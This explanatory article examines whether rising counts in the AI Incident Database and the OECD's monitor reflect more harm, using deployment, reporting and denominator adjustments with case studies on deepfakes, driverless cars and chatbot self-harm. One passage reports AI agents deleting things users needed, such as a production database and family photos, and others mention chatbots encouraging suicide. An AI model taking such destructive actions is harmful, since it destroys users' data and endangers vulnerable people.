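# Do rising AI incident counts mean more harm? Adjusting for deployment and reporting

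## What the incident counts record and why they can rise

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Examples include a chatbot allegedly encouraging a user's suicide and a robotaxi driving into floodwater. Few laws require companies to report such events, so most public counts come from databases of news coverage. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs one well-known database, the AI Incident Database (AIID), which relies on people to submit reports and editors to review them. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs another, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which finds its entries automatically.

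Both counts have risen consistently and sharply, according to *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). The chapter reports that AIID recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, after staying under 100 a year until 2022. AIM's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. Both databases have kept growing since. AIID's sequential entry numbers rose from 1470 at the end of April 2026 to 1828 by mid-November, according to the AI Incident Database home page. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,565 entries in early December.

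AI incident counts can rise because AI is doing more harm, either because it has become more dangerous to use or because people use it more. They can also rise because journalists and database editors catch more of the harm that occurs.

### How an entry gets into each database

Anyone can send a report to AIID. Most submissions are news articles, but some are legal filings, academic papers or social media posts. An editor then decides whether the report describes an incident. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, defined an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated." They called this definition "eventy", meaning that something has to have happened. A story about a Chinese AI "prosecutor" did not qualify because no harm had yet followed, nor did a general warning about deepfakes in online dating,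 because it lacked a specific case. The editors file such reports separately as "issues".

A small group submits most of the reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions over the life of the database, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles about incidents that they come across in their reading, rather than searching systematically.

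The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how AIM uses language models instead of volunteers. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same happening into an "event", and passes on the events with AI-related tags. One language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the majority label, so an event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards. A model then compares the event with the ten most similar entries already in AIM and decides whether to merge it with one of them. The procedure runs daily on events that are one to four days old.

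The OECD defines an incident by its result. The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

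A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident but has not yet done so. The category is broad. The hazards that OECD software added in the first days of December 2026 included a Swiss regulator's warning about cyberattacks, Elon Musk's remarks on human extinction and a forecast that advanced AI could wipe out asset values.

In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in AIID and 14,530 entries in AIM, about ten times as many. Excluding the 5,312 AIM entries that are hazards leaves 9,218, still more than six times AIID's total. Much of the remaining gap plausibly comes from AIM's broader search. AIM scans news in many languages, while AIID depends on what its contributors read, most of it in English. AIM also splits some incidents into several entries when coverage lasts more than four days, and it includes some composite narratives, which are entries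 based on stories about a pattern or many cases rather than one event. AIID's editors try to filter these out. They also sometimes group closely related events under one title, which lowers their count.

Removing the hazards from AIM's count does not make the two databases equivalent, because AIID's definition of an incident includes near harm, whereas AIM classifies an AI-driven cyberattack on Greek ministries that defenders stopped in time as a hazard. The tenfold gap therefore mostly reflects differences in what each project collects and how, and neither total is an estimate of how much harm AI causes.

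### Event dates and moving totals

The yearly AIID figures in the AI Index appear to count incidents by when they happened, not when someone submitted them. Stanford HAI's chart begins in 2012, eight years before AIID launched. The figures for 2022 are stronger evidence. McGregor and colleagues reported that December that the database had more than doubled during the year, to slightly over 400 incidents, so editors must have added more than 200 in 2022. The yearly series has only about 104 incidents for 2022. That estimate works backward from 233 incidents in 2024, using the 50% annual growth from 2022 to 2024 that Booth (2026) gave in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, an article for TIME magazine.

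Because incidents are counted by event date, totals for past years keep growing as older incidents are added. Stanford HAI noted that AIID's editors continually update the numbers for previous years, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) carries the same warning. People using the database can therefore get different totals for the same year. The news outlet Cybernews counted 346 incidents for 2025, according to TechRound, while Stanford HAI counted 362.

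Entries added later can change the apparent growth in incidents between two years. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), written by an editor of AIID, lists the 148 entries that the database gained from May through July 2026, with their event dates. Among the first 122 entries, 37 concern events from 2025 and four concern events from 2024. If Stanford HAI took its counts before May, these additions alone would raise its 2025 count from 362 to 399 and its 2024 count from 233 to 237. The 2025 count would then be 1.68 times the 2024 count, instead of 1.55 times, only because more past events had been recorded.

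Some of the additions reflect what an editor chose to look for. Reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election prompted Atherton to read the local press more closely and then work backward in time. Six of the 2025 additions came from that search. The *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for February to April describes how, in the previous quarter, Atherton had run concentrated searches of Balkan and other Southeastern European news for incidents that AIID had missed. Atherton warned readers not to treat the resulting clusters as measures of how often harm occurs in a place or period. Other additions arrive late. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean reporting delay of 170 days for 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles.

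AIM's totals for past years can also change. The OECD replaced its older machine-learning classifier with language models in November 2024 and has been relabelling earlier entries with the new method.

### Three factors in one number

Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues both argue that a raw count mixes three things: how much people use the systems, how often a use leads to harm, and how likely a harmful event is to enter the record. For one type of harm in one period, the relation is a product:

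**N = E × h × p**

Here N is the number of entries in the database. E is the exposure, the number of opportunities for the harm to occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. The harm rate h is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. The recording probability p is the chance that a harmful event ends up in the database. Suppose that a fleet of robotaxis drives 10 million miles and causes two injuries per million miles. That makes 20 injuries. If one injury in four reaches the database, it will hold five entries. (The formula assumes one entry per event, so an analyst has to remove duplicates first.)

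To compare two years, divide one year's equation by the other's. The growth in N equals the growth in E times the growth in h times the growth in p, and therefore

**growth in h = growth in N ÷ (growth in E × growth in p)**

AIID's count grew 1.55-fold from 2024 to 2025. The table below shows what that growth would imply under different assumptions about changes in exposure and recording probability. These changes are invented, and the calculation treats the AIID total as if it covered a single type of harm.

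| Change in E (invented) | Change in p (invented) | Implied change in h | Implied change in total harm, E × h |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | × 1.55 | × 1.55 |
| × 3 | none | × 0.52 | × 1.55 |
| × 3 | × 0.5 | × 1.04 | × 3.11 |
| × 3 | × 2 | × 0.26 | × 0.78 |

If exposure tripled and recording stayed the same, each use became about half as harmful, but total harm still rose by 55%. If the chance that an incident was recorded also halved, perhaps because journalists lost interest in a familiar story, the harm rate barely changed and total harm tripled. In the last row, harm falls even though the count rises by 55%.

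The last column depends only on N and p. To judge whether AI did more harm, we need to know how recording changed, but not how much AI was used. We need both p and E only if we want to know whether AI became more dangerous per use. People who argue about a rising count often confuse these two questions, and a reply such as "but usage tripled" addresses only the second.

The formula works for one type of harm at a time. A database total is a sum of many such products, each with its own exposure, harm rate and recording probability. For robotaxi collisions, E might be miles. For fabricated citations in court filings, it might be the number of filings that lawyers draft with a chatbot, and for deepfake scams, the number of people fraudsters target. Miles and court filings can't be added together, so the total has no single E and therefore no single h. The mixture of harms also changes over time.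 Booth reported that autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation algorithms were among the systems that appeared most often in AIID before 2023. Since then, deepfake video has outnumbered all three combined. A single curve for "AI incidents" also hides opposite trends, since reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use, especially scams, had grown eightfold since 2022.

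The count also doesn't reflect severity, because each entry adds one to the total whatever happened in it. In the AI Incident Database, entry 1535 concerns the suicide of a Montreal web developer after conversations with ChatGPT, while entry 1503 concerns a system that skipped and misannounced graduates' names at a college commencement in Arizona. Entry 1824 covers a romance scam in Taiwan with more than 20,000 alleged victims, and the next entry covers an autonomous bus in Japan that hit a stone wall without injuring anyone. A year with fewer entries could easily have more deaths or larger losses.

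### From counts to claims

Writers who use the counts often start with careful wording. Stanford HAI's chapter highlights use the phrase "Documented AI incidents continued to rise", which is accurate as long as the reader notices the word "documented". The sentence gives the two AIID totals but no figures for AI use or reporting, so readers have to work out for themselves why the count rose. The OECD's announcement of AIM blurred the difference between incidents and reports. Its heading was "AI incidents are increasing rapidly worldwide", but the text below claimed only that incident *reports* were increasing rapidly.

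Booth's January 2026 article for TIME opened by saying that AI's potential for harm has become clearer as AI has spread, and then cited AIID's growth. It later quoted Atherton's caution that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny and that journalists cover only a subset of real incidents. The full article gives a fair account, but someone who reads only the first paragraph would see the trend without these caveats.

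In early February 2026, Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for the preceding three months, a post on the AIID blog, described 108 new entries under headings that included "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model." The post was an editor's informal reading of a batch of entries, some of them about events from years earlier, and it did not estimate how common such fraud was or whether it had become more common. Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that deepfake fraud was taking place on an industrial scale, attributing the finding to a "study". Abraham and colleagues, one of whom works for the organisation behind AIID, cite this episode as a sign of how much the public wants such pronouncements and how much care they require. The claim about deepfake fraud may well be true, but a batch of new entries cannot establish it, because the batch depends on what the press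 covered and what the editors processed that quarter.

The databases are still useful for some questions, such as whether a harm occurs at all, which a single well-documented case can settle. Among the entries from February to April 2026, Atherton described several in which AI agents reportedly deleted things their users needed, including a company's production database and a folder with 15 years of family photos. People who thought such failures were hypothetical can now examine these cases without knowing how much AI agents are used.

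A count also gives a minimum number of incidents. Between November 2025 and July 2026, AIID's editors added at least four entries about people whom police arrested after an alleged facial recognition error, in Nevada, North Dakota, Maryland and Florida. If the allegations are true, there have been at least four such arrests, however many others the press didn't report. Mengesha and colleagues similarly use incident databases to set a lower bound for their estimates of total harm. They consider this bound reasonable for most kinds of harm, even where a database counts some incidents twice, because so much harm goes unreported.

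AIID's founders modeled it on databases in aviation and computer security so that people could learn from individual cases. An investigator who wants to prevent the next wrongful arrest has more use for the details of the four known cases than for their number. Those details include which system produced the match, what the officers did to check it, and how long the mistake took to come to light. McGregor and colleagues proposed collecting many variants of the same failure in chatbots and other generative systems, so that developers could test new systems against inputs that had already caused harm.

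## Testing whether reporting has changed

Whether a rising count means more total harm depends on how p, the recording probability, has changed. A rise in p from 10% to 15.5% would explain all of AIID's growth from 2024 to 2025 without any additional harm. Nobody can measure p directly, because that would require a complete list of harmful events, including those missing from every database. But an analyst can look for signs that p has changed by examining the steps between an event and its database entry, and then comparing the count with other records.

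### Six filters between an event and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel with six filters. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model, in a country where English is not the main language, that penalises people who live in certain postcodes. This harm would have to pass each filter in turn:

1. Detection: someone has to be able to notice the harm. A rejected applicant sees one refusal, not a pattern across postcodes.
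2. Attribution: someone has to recognise it as a failure of AI, rather than blame the bank's rules or a clerk.
3. Recording: someone has to create a record of the harm, and the record has to survive.
4. Disclosure: the record has to reach a person who reports it, such as a journalist.
5. Capture: the database has to pick up the report. An article about unfair lending that never mentions AI would not reach AIM, which receives only news events that include AI concepts, according to the OECD.
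6. Scope: the report has to fit the database's definition. AIID's editors would file a general article about biased credit scoring as an issue, not an incident.

The credit-scoring harm probably never gets that far. In the example, no applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about the model, and the bank eventually replaces it. A fatal driverless-car collision that a regulator investigates nearly always gets through, as does a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States. Bias cases that go through the courts fall in between. The databases tend to record sudden, dramatic harm to English speakers who have the means to complain, and to miss harm that is slow, diffuse or hard to trace to a machine.

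The recording probability, p, is the product of the six pass rates. If every filter lets through 80% of what reaches it, p is only 26%. Doubling any one pass rate doubles p if the other five stay the same.

A low recording probability p does not by itself distort a trend. If a database misses 95% of a certain harm in both years, its growth figure for that harm is still right. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this to compare two periods, provided the measurement method stays fixed. But the error cancels only within one type of harm. Suppose a database records half of all robotaxi injuries and 2% of unfair credit refusals. If injuries rise from 20 to 40 while refusals fall from 1,000 to 900, the count grows from 30 to 38, even though the total number of harmful events fell from 1,020 to 940 and neither recording probability changed.

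Journalists' attention shifts between types of harm. An analysis of news reports up to January 2022, published by the AI Incident Database, found that coverage of self-driving vehicles kept growing after 2018 while coverage of robot accidents declined. It also found that by 2019 attention had turned to systems with wider social effects, such as predictive policing. The analysis links this to the spread of machine learning in companies and governments, so some of the shift may reflect real changes in harm.

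Incident reporting depends partly on what companies choose to disclose. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared incidents from AIID, AIM and a third database with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For 1,901 incidents, the study had filings by the companies involved from both before and after the event. The companies reported fewer than 2% of these incidents. The paper also cites a study by Chincholikar and Chawla, which found that companies rarely mention specific AI incidents in filings made afterwards.

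The share of S&P 500 companies that name AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. But a general warning, such as one that chatbots may give harmful answers, does not add an event to an incident database, so this increase probably had little effect on p.

All 1,901 incidents were already in a public database, so the study cannot show how many more the companies know about. The number may be large. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post, the September Axios article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, many of them not yet public. Some came from tests in which the companies deliberately provoked their models. If the companies started to publish such incidents routinely, the count could jump without any change in how the models behave.

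### Duplicates and composite narratives

AIM's four-day processing window can turn one incident into several entries, and Mengesha and colleagues found many duplicates despite AIM's check against existing entries. A death can be reported again when the family sues, a court holds a hearing or the company settles, so the number of entries per case depends on how long journalists keep covering it.

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, then read the matches to pick out the individual cases.

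| Count | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, matching entries | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| AIM, individual cases | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| AIID, matching entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| AIID, individual cases | 2 | 6 | × 3 |

AIM had eight matching entries for each individual case in 2024 and about 26 in 2025. Most of the apparent growth came from this rise in entries per case. The excluded entries were repeat coverage and composite narratives about how chatbots tend to respond badly. Of the six AIID matches from 2025 that were not individual cases, three were reports of safety tests and three were composite narratives.

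Composite narratives distort the count even more if an analyst counts victims instead of entries. One of the three composite narratives in AIID was based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal ideation, and another on an assessment of harmful chatbot personas across several platforms. The estimated total rose from two instances of harm in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, and those two entries account for almost all of the 2025 figure.

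The cleaned counts are still higher for 2025, but they are too small to establish growth. If the true rate had been the same in both years, four cases would split at least three to one in favour of 2025 about 31% of the time, and eight cases would split at least six to two about 14% of the time. The counts from the two databases can't simply be added together, because the databases probably contain some of the same cases.

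The same cleaning shrinks the full AIM database. Allmendinger and colleagues collected its entries in early September 2026, screened them for actual harm, grouped those about the same event and merged any that AIID or the third database already had. This left 6,129 additional incidents since 2016. AIM listed about 18,579 incidents and hazards in late October, so roughly two-thirds of its entries were hazards, repeats, events already in another database or stories that failed the screening.

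### Incidents as a share of AI news

When journalists write more about AI in general, they probably also cover more of its failures. One way to adjust for this is to divide the number of incidents by the number of AI-related news events. The OECD publishes this share alongside AIM's count and notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. In a conference presentation, the OECD described the share as stable. Either way, incidents have not grown faster than AI news as a whole.

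The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) applies the same idea within AIM. It sorts media reports into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that the share of coverage grows for some themes, shrinks for some and fluctuates for others. Because the shares add up to 100%, a theme's share can fall even as its number of incidents rises.

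A fall in incidents as a share of AI news is weak evidence about p. Suppose AI news grows from 1,000 events to 3,000, mostly because of product launches and company earnings, while incidents grow from 100 to 200. The share falls from 10% to 6.7%, but harm may have doubled, because more articles about product launches don't make a journalist more likely to report a wrongful arrest. AI news also grows because people use AI more, so dividing incidents by AI news removes some of the growth in exposure along with the growth in attention. A falling share can refute the claim that incidents are taking up more of the news about AI, but it can't separate changes in p from changes in E.

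### A model of deepfake incidents

Abraham and colleagues tried to separate them with a statistical model. They took 296 deepfake incidents that AIID had recorded between March 2017 and September 2025 and modelled the monthly count with a negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary a lot from month to month:

**log(expected incidents) = a + b₁ × time + b₂ × time² + b₃ × attention + log(exposure)**

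The measure of exposure was the number of stars given to eight open-source deepfake tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects they like or want to follow. Each star loses half its weight every 24 months, because old tools fall out of use. The model assumes that doubling this weighted count doubles the expected number of incidents. The measure of attention was worldwide Google searches for "deepfake".

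They then compared each month's actual count with the model's prediction. They called the difference, on a logarithmic scale, "excess risk" and ran an algorithm to find when its average shifted. The main result was a break in March 2022. Excess risk had mostly been below its long-run average before then, but it averaged 0.43 standard deviations above it over the next 43 months.

The adjustment for attention is uncertain. An increase of one standard deviation in searches goes with 1.88 times as many incidents, but the estimate is not statistically significant (p = 0.121, the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if there were none). The standard error Abraham and colleagues report implies a 95% range from about 0.85 to 4.2, so an increase of that size may go with anything from slightly fewer incidents to about four times as many.

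People also search for deepfakes because deepfakes have harmed someone, a deeper problem that a more precise estimate would not solve. Abraham and colleagues mention that the fake images of Taylor Swift in January 2024 sharply increased global attention. If real harm rises and searches rise in response, the regression attributes part of the increase to attention and removes it from the excess risk. The time terms remove more, since the model treats any smooth growth over the years as expected. The remaining excess risk measures the departure from a fitted curve, not the level of risk.

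The March 2022 break also came too early to have been caused by Roop and FaceFusion, two face-swapping programs. Abraham and colleagues write that the break coincided with the programs' mainstream release, but the GitHub repositories of both date from 2023, more than a year later.

The estimated date of the break also depends on the settings of the analysis. When Abraham and colleagues reran it with different decay rates for the stars, the main break fell in February 2022 or September 2021. The September date came from the 24-month half-life, which had given March 2022 in the main analysis. A setting that allows more breaks puts the start of the elevated period in January 2023. It also shows excess risk back near its average from February to September 2025. AIID recorded more deepfake incidents a month then than in any other period (13.2), but the exposure index had grown enough to offset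 the increase. The claim that risk stayed high for 43 months therefore depends on how many breaks the algorithm allows.

The recorded number of deepfake incidents rose from about 0.2 a month before mid-2020 to 6.5 a month after the supposed break. There are also signs that recording changed. Incidents from before 2019 often took several years to surface, whereas since 2021 the median delay has been one day. Faster reporting doesn't prove that a larger share of incidents gets reported, but it would be surprising if that share, p, had stayed the same. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that no adjustment can fully separate the spread of deepfakes from increased vigilance.

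### AIID against California's collision records

Driverless cars allow a more direct test. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, whether or not the press covers them. If AIID recorded a steady fraction of such collisions, its monthly count of them should rise and fall with the DMV's.

Abraham and colleagues found almost no such relationship. The correlation between the two series was r = 0.123, so one accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Slow reporting does not explain the weak correlation, because shifting the series against each other by up to six months raised it to 0.199 at most, which was not statistically significant.

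They also assigned each month in both series to one of six phases, such as "Rapid Expansion", based on the level and trend of the count. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa divides this improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible: (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

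Some of that disagreement was unavoidable. AIID had no incidents in 46 of the months, so its phase in those months was "No Evidenced Occurrence". California's series never entered that phase, because companies reported at least one collision every month. The two series were in the same phase in 13 of the other 39 months.

The dates of the comparison are also inconsistent. Abraham and colleagues say that it covers January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but they give its length as 85 months, and their percentages fit 85. An 85-month series would have to start in February 2018 or end in January 2026. In their analysis of the robotaxi company Cruise, they number October 2023 as month 57, which fits a January 2019 start if the count begins at zero. The series may therefore run 11 months past the end of their AIID data. If those extra months were counted as having no incidents, they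 would have distorted both r and kappa. Measuring the distortion would require recalculating both with matching dates.

Even with correct dates, the two sources are unlikely to agree perfectly, because they record different things. California's file includes minor collisions, while AIID mostly has events that made the news, including near misses and software faults without a crash. AIID also covers other states and countries. Its 75 incidents in this category include a navigation app that allegedly led drivers toward wildfires and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, neither of which belongs in California's file of driverless-car collisions. A low correlation therefore doesn't show that AIID misses serious crashes. Testing that would require comparing only serious collisions in California.

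Cruise's suspension is easier to interpret. After the company stopped operating in October 2023, its reported collisions fell from 6–8 a month to almost none. AIID's series instead rose slightly, though not significantly, as media coverage surged. Someone relying on AIID alone would not have known that one of the two largest sources of collisions had disappeared.

Abraham and colleagues argue that by reading individual reports, experts can find turning points that the statistics miss. From AIID's entries, they chose a Cruise crash in June 2022, which they took as a sign of the company's expansion, and the October 2023 incident in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The nearest breaks in California's series are in December 2021 and August 2023. These dates are reasonably close, but the test was not blind because the researchers already knew the industry's history when they chose the events.

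Finally, Abraham and colleagues divided AIID's incidents by the autonomous miles that companies had reported to California. From December 2020 to November 2024 there were 39 incidents and 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly rate fell by an average of 0.023 per month, which they take to suggest that the growth of the fleets, not rising danger, drives the number of incidents. But the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had not changed, a trend at least this steep in either direction would appear about 27% of the time. The incidents also come from several places, while the miles come only from California, so if companies expanded faster elsewhere, the calculated rate could rise even while the cars became safer.

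## Turning a count into a rate for one kind of harm

The rate for driverless cars in California was unreliable because the incidents came from several places but the miles came from only one. For most other uses of AI, people don't even agree on what to divide the incidents by.

### Choosing the denominator

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, discusses hospitals, where AI systems help with diagnosis, triage and treatment. Santoro is a management professor who has advised AIID and its partners on classifying incidents. A hospital could divide its count of harmful events by any of these:

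- Model outputs: every prediction, risk score or warning that a system generates, whether or not a clinician sees it. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds.
- AI-assisted decisions: every case in which a system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. Most electronic health records don't log these separately, although they could.
- Patient encounters: every encounter in which an AI system is active. This is the easiest to estimate, but it gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that decided the treatment.

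Suppose AI contributes to harm in 10 patients in a year with 1 million outputs, 20,000 AI-assisted decisions and 5,000 encounters. The harm rate is then 0.01 per thousand outputs, 0.5 per thousand decisions or 2 per thousand encounters. The choice of denominator can also change the trend. If the hospital installs software that recalculates every patient's risk score each hour, the number of outputs may double and the rate per output may halve, even though just as many patients are harmed.

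Santoro argues that each denominator implies a different view of who is responsible. A rate per output treats harm as a property of the model, which suggests the developer is responsible. A rate per decision also depends on how clinicians respond to the recommendations, and a rate per encounter suggests the hospital is responsible, because it chose where to use AI. None of these rates shows that AI caused the harm. To show that, the hospital would have to compare outcomes for patients treated with and without AI.

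For unfair rejections in hiring, the denominator should be the number of hiring decisions that AI influenced. Employers don't have to disclose that number, and no regulator collects it. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but adoption figures like this one don't measure how many decisions AI influenced.

Santoro also wants hospitals to break their rates down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because an average can hide a group that is doing worse. In a hospital with 9,000 insured and 1,000 uninsured patients, for example, the number harmed might fall from 90 to 60 among the insured and rise from 10 to 20 among the uninsured. The overall rate would fall from 1% to 0.8%, while the rate for uninsured patients would double from 1% to 2%.

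### From a question to a classification

Mengesha and colleagues developed a procedure in which the analyst first chooses the denominator by filling in a template: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject, O is the opportunity for harm, R is the risk event to count, and T is the period. S and O together define the exposure, E.

The analyst then estimates total harm and exposure separately for two periods. Total harm, E × h, includes events that no database recorded. If a good source for total harm exists, the analyst doesn't need to know the recording probability, p.

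Mengesha and colleagues grade the evidence for each estimate:

1. Direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
2. A combination of proxies, such as survey results multiplied by census figures.
3. A plausible range from experts, where no public data support even a rough estimate.
4. Abstention, where that range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

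The weaker of the two grades sets the confidence in the result. The trends in the harm rate and in exposure determine the class.

| Class | Harm rate | Exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | rises | rises | urgent attention |
| Mitigating | falls | rises | close monitoring |
| Concentrating | rises | falls | targeted measures |
| Receding | falls | falls | continue the current strategy |

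If the evidence cannot establish one of the trends, the question is unclassifiable.

To carry uncertainty through to the result, the analyst gives each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and twice the estimate. A computer draws random values for all four quantities many times and classifies each draw. The trend in the rate comes from a subtraction:

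**change in log(rate) = change in log(harm) − change in log(exposure)**

A draw counts as unclassifiable if either trend lies within about 5% of zero. A final adjustment lowers the weight of the four named classes when the draws disagree about a trend's direction. If 80% of draws show a falling rate and 20% a rising one, the named classes can receive at most 60% of the total weight (80% minus 20%), and the rest goes to "unclassifiable".

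The analyst chooses the uncertainty factors by judgement. The simulation shows what follows from them, but it can't correct a factor that is too small.

### Driverless cars

Companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 crashes with injury or property damage in its records for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The rate therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 crashes per million miles (they give 5.4), and they classified the trend as mitigating.

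The crash data for driverless cars come without mileage, although Santoro calls these cars the one area of AI where the denominator problem largely does not exist. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far these travel. Some commenters wanted the agency to collect mileage, but it declined in a regulatory notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), because it uses the reports as an early warning of defects and not to compare the technologies.

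The mileage for 2025 is an extrapolation. The last industry total that Mengesha and colleagues had was 145 million miles as of May 2025, from the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA). To extend it to the end of the year, they first estimated from Waymo's announcements that its cars, the largest operator's, had driven about 170 million miles in total by December. Waymo later reported 170.7 million, close to their estimate.

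Mengesha and colleagues then scaled Waymo's total up to the whole industry. Waymo accounted for about 49% of the industry's miles as of May 2025 and for 68% of the crash reports. The mileage share implies an industry total of about 347 million miles, and the crash-report share implies 250 million. They took roughly the average, 300 million, and subtracted about 113 million for earlier years. The crash-report share is a poor guide to mileage because it equals Waymo's share of the miles only if Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as everyone else's. The calculation is supposed to find the number of crashes per mile.

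The extrapolation could be far off without changing the direction of the trend. At the 2024 rate, 1,021 crashes correspond to about 108 million miles, so the rate fell if the cars drove more than that in 2025, and Waymo alone probably did. NBC Bay Area reported 25.3 million driverless miles for the company through July 2024, and EVMagz reported 96 million through June 2025. If Waymo drove at an even pace between those dates, it covered more than 110 million miles in 2025.

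However, the reporting rule changed on June 16, 2025, when NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect. Companies previously had to report crashes with any property damage. The new rule lets them leave out a crash with no more than $1,000 in expected damage, unless their car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. They must still report any crash that causes an injury needing hospital treatment, sets off an airbag, requires a tow or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. NHTSA wanted to filter out minor collisions in which another driver hits a stationary driverless car. It also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash.

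Waymo (2025) warned in its data release notes that counts of property-damage crashes from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Mengesha and colleagues did not adjust for this, although most of the crashes they counted involved only property damage. Part of the fall from 9.4 to 5.5 may therefore be a fall in p.

The size of this effect is unknown, but a rough calculation shows that it could matter. Suppose 600 of the 1,021 crashes happened after the change, and the new rule removed 40% of the crashes that companies would previously have reported. Under the old rule, companies would have reported 1,000 crashes instead of those 600, for a yearly total of 1,421. A 40% cut is conceivable because Waymo calculates that 41% of its reported collisions changed the speed of either vehicle by less than 1 mph.

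| Assumption for 2025 | Crashes | Million miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 1,021 | 187 | 5.5 |
| Waymo drove 49% of all miles | 1,021 | 234 | 4.4 |
| Waymo drove 68% of all miles | 1,021 | 137 | 7.5 |
| Old reporting rule, published mileage | 1,421 | 187 | 7.6 |
| Old reporting rule, Waymo drove 68% | 1,421 | 137 | 10.4 |

Neither problem alone reverses the trend, but with both, in the last row, the rate is higher than 2024's 9.4. Mengesha and colleagues gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%, using an uncertainty factor of only 1.1 for the crash counts. An undercount like the one in this example would require a factor of about 1.4. A falling rate is still more likely, but 91% is too confident. An analyst could avoid the reporting problem by comparing only crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, which the new rule should hardly affect.

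A different question is whether driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and the company counted 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Its estimate for human drivers in the same areas is 3.77, so Waymo's rate is 82% lower. The human figure comes from police reports, which Waymo corrected for p because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

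The company did this analysis itself, although it publishes the data so that others can check it. The result affects what a rising crash count means, because if driverless miles replace human ones, crashes involving driverless cars can increase while the total number of people injured on the roads falls. It doesn't show whether the cars became safer between 2024 and 2025.

### Chatbots and self-harm

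Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of conversations in which US users sought support and a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Incident databases rarely record such conversations unless someone was physically harmed, so the estimates use OpenAI's figures, ChatGPT's user numbers and web traffic shares.

They first estimated how many people in the US used any chatbot each week, from ChatGPT's worldwide user numbers, its US share and its share of web traffic to chatbots. This estimate rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They multiplied it by 0.15%, the share of weekly ChatGPT users whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024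 and 12 million in 2025.

OpenAI published the 0.15% figure as an initial estimate in October 2025. Mengesha and colleagues applied it to both years and to every chatbot, so the threefold rise in exposure reflects only the growth in users. If people became more willing to discuss suicide with a chatbot, exposure rose more than threefold.

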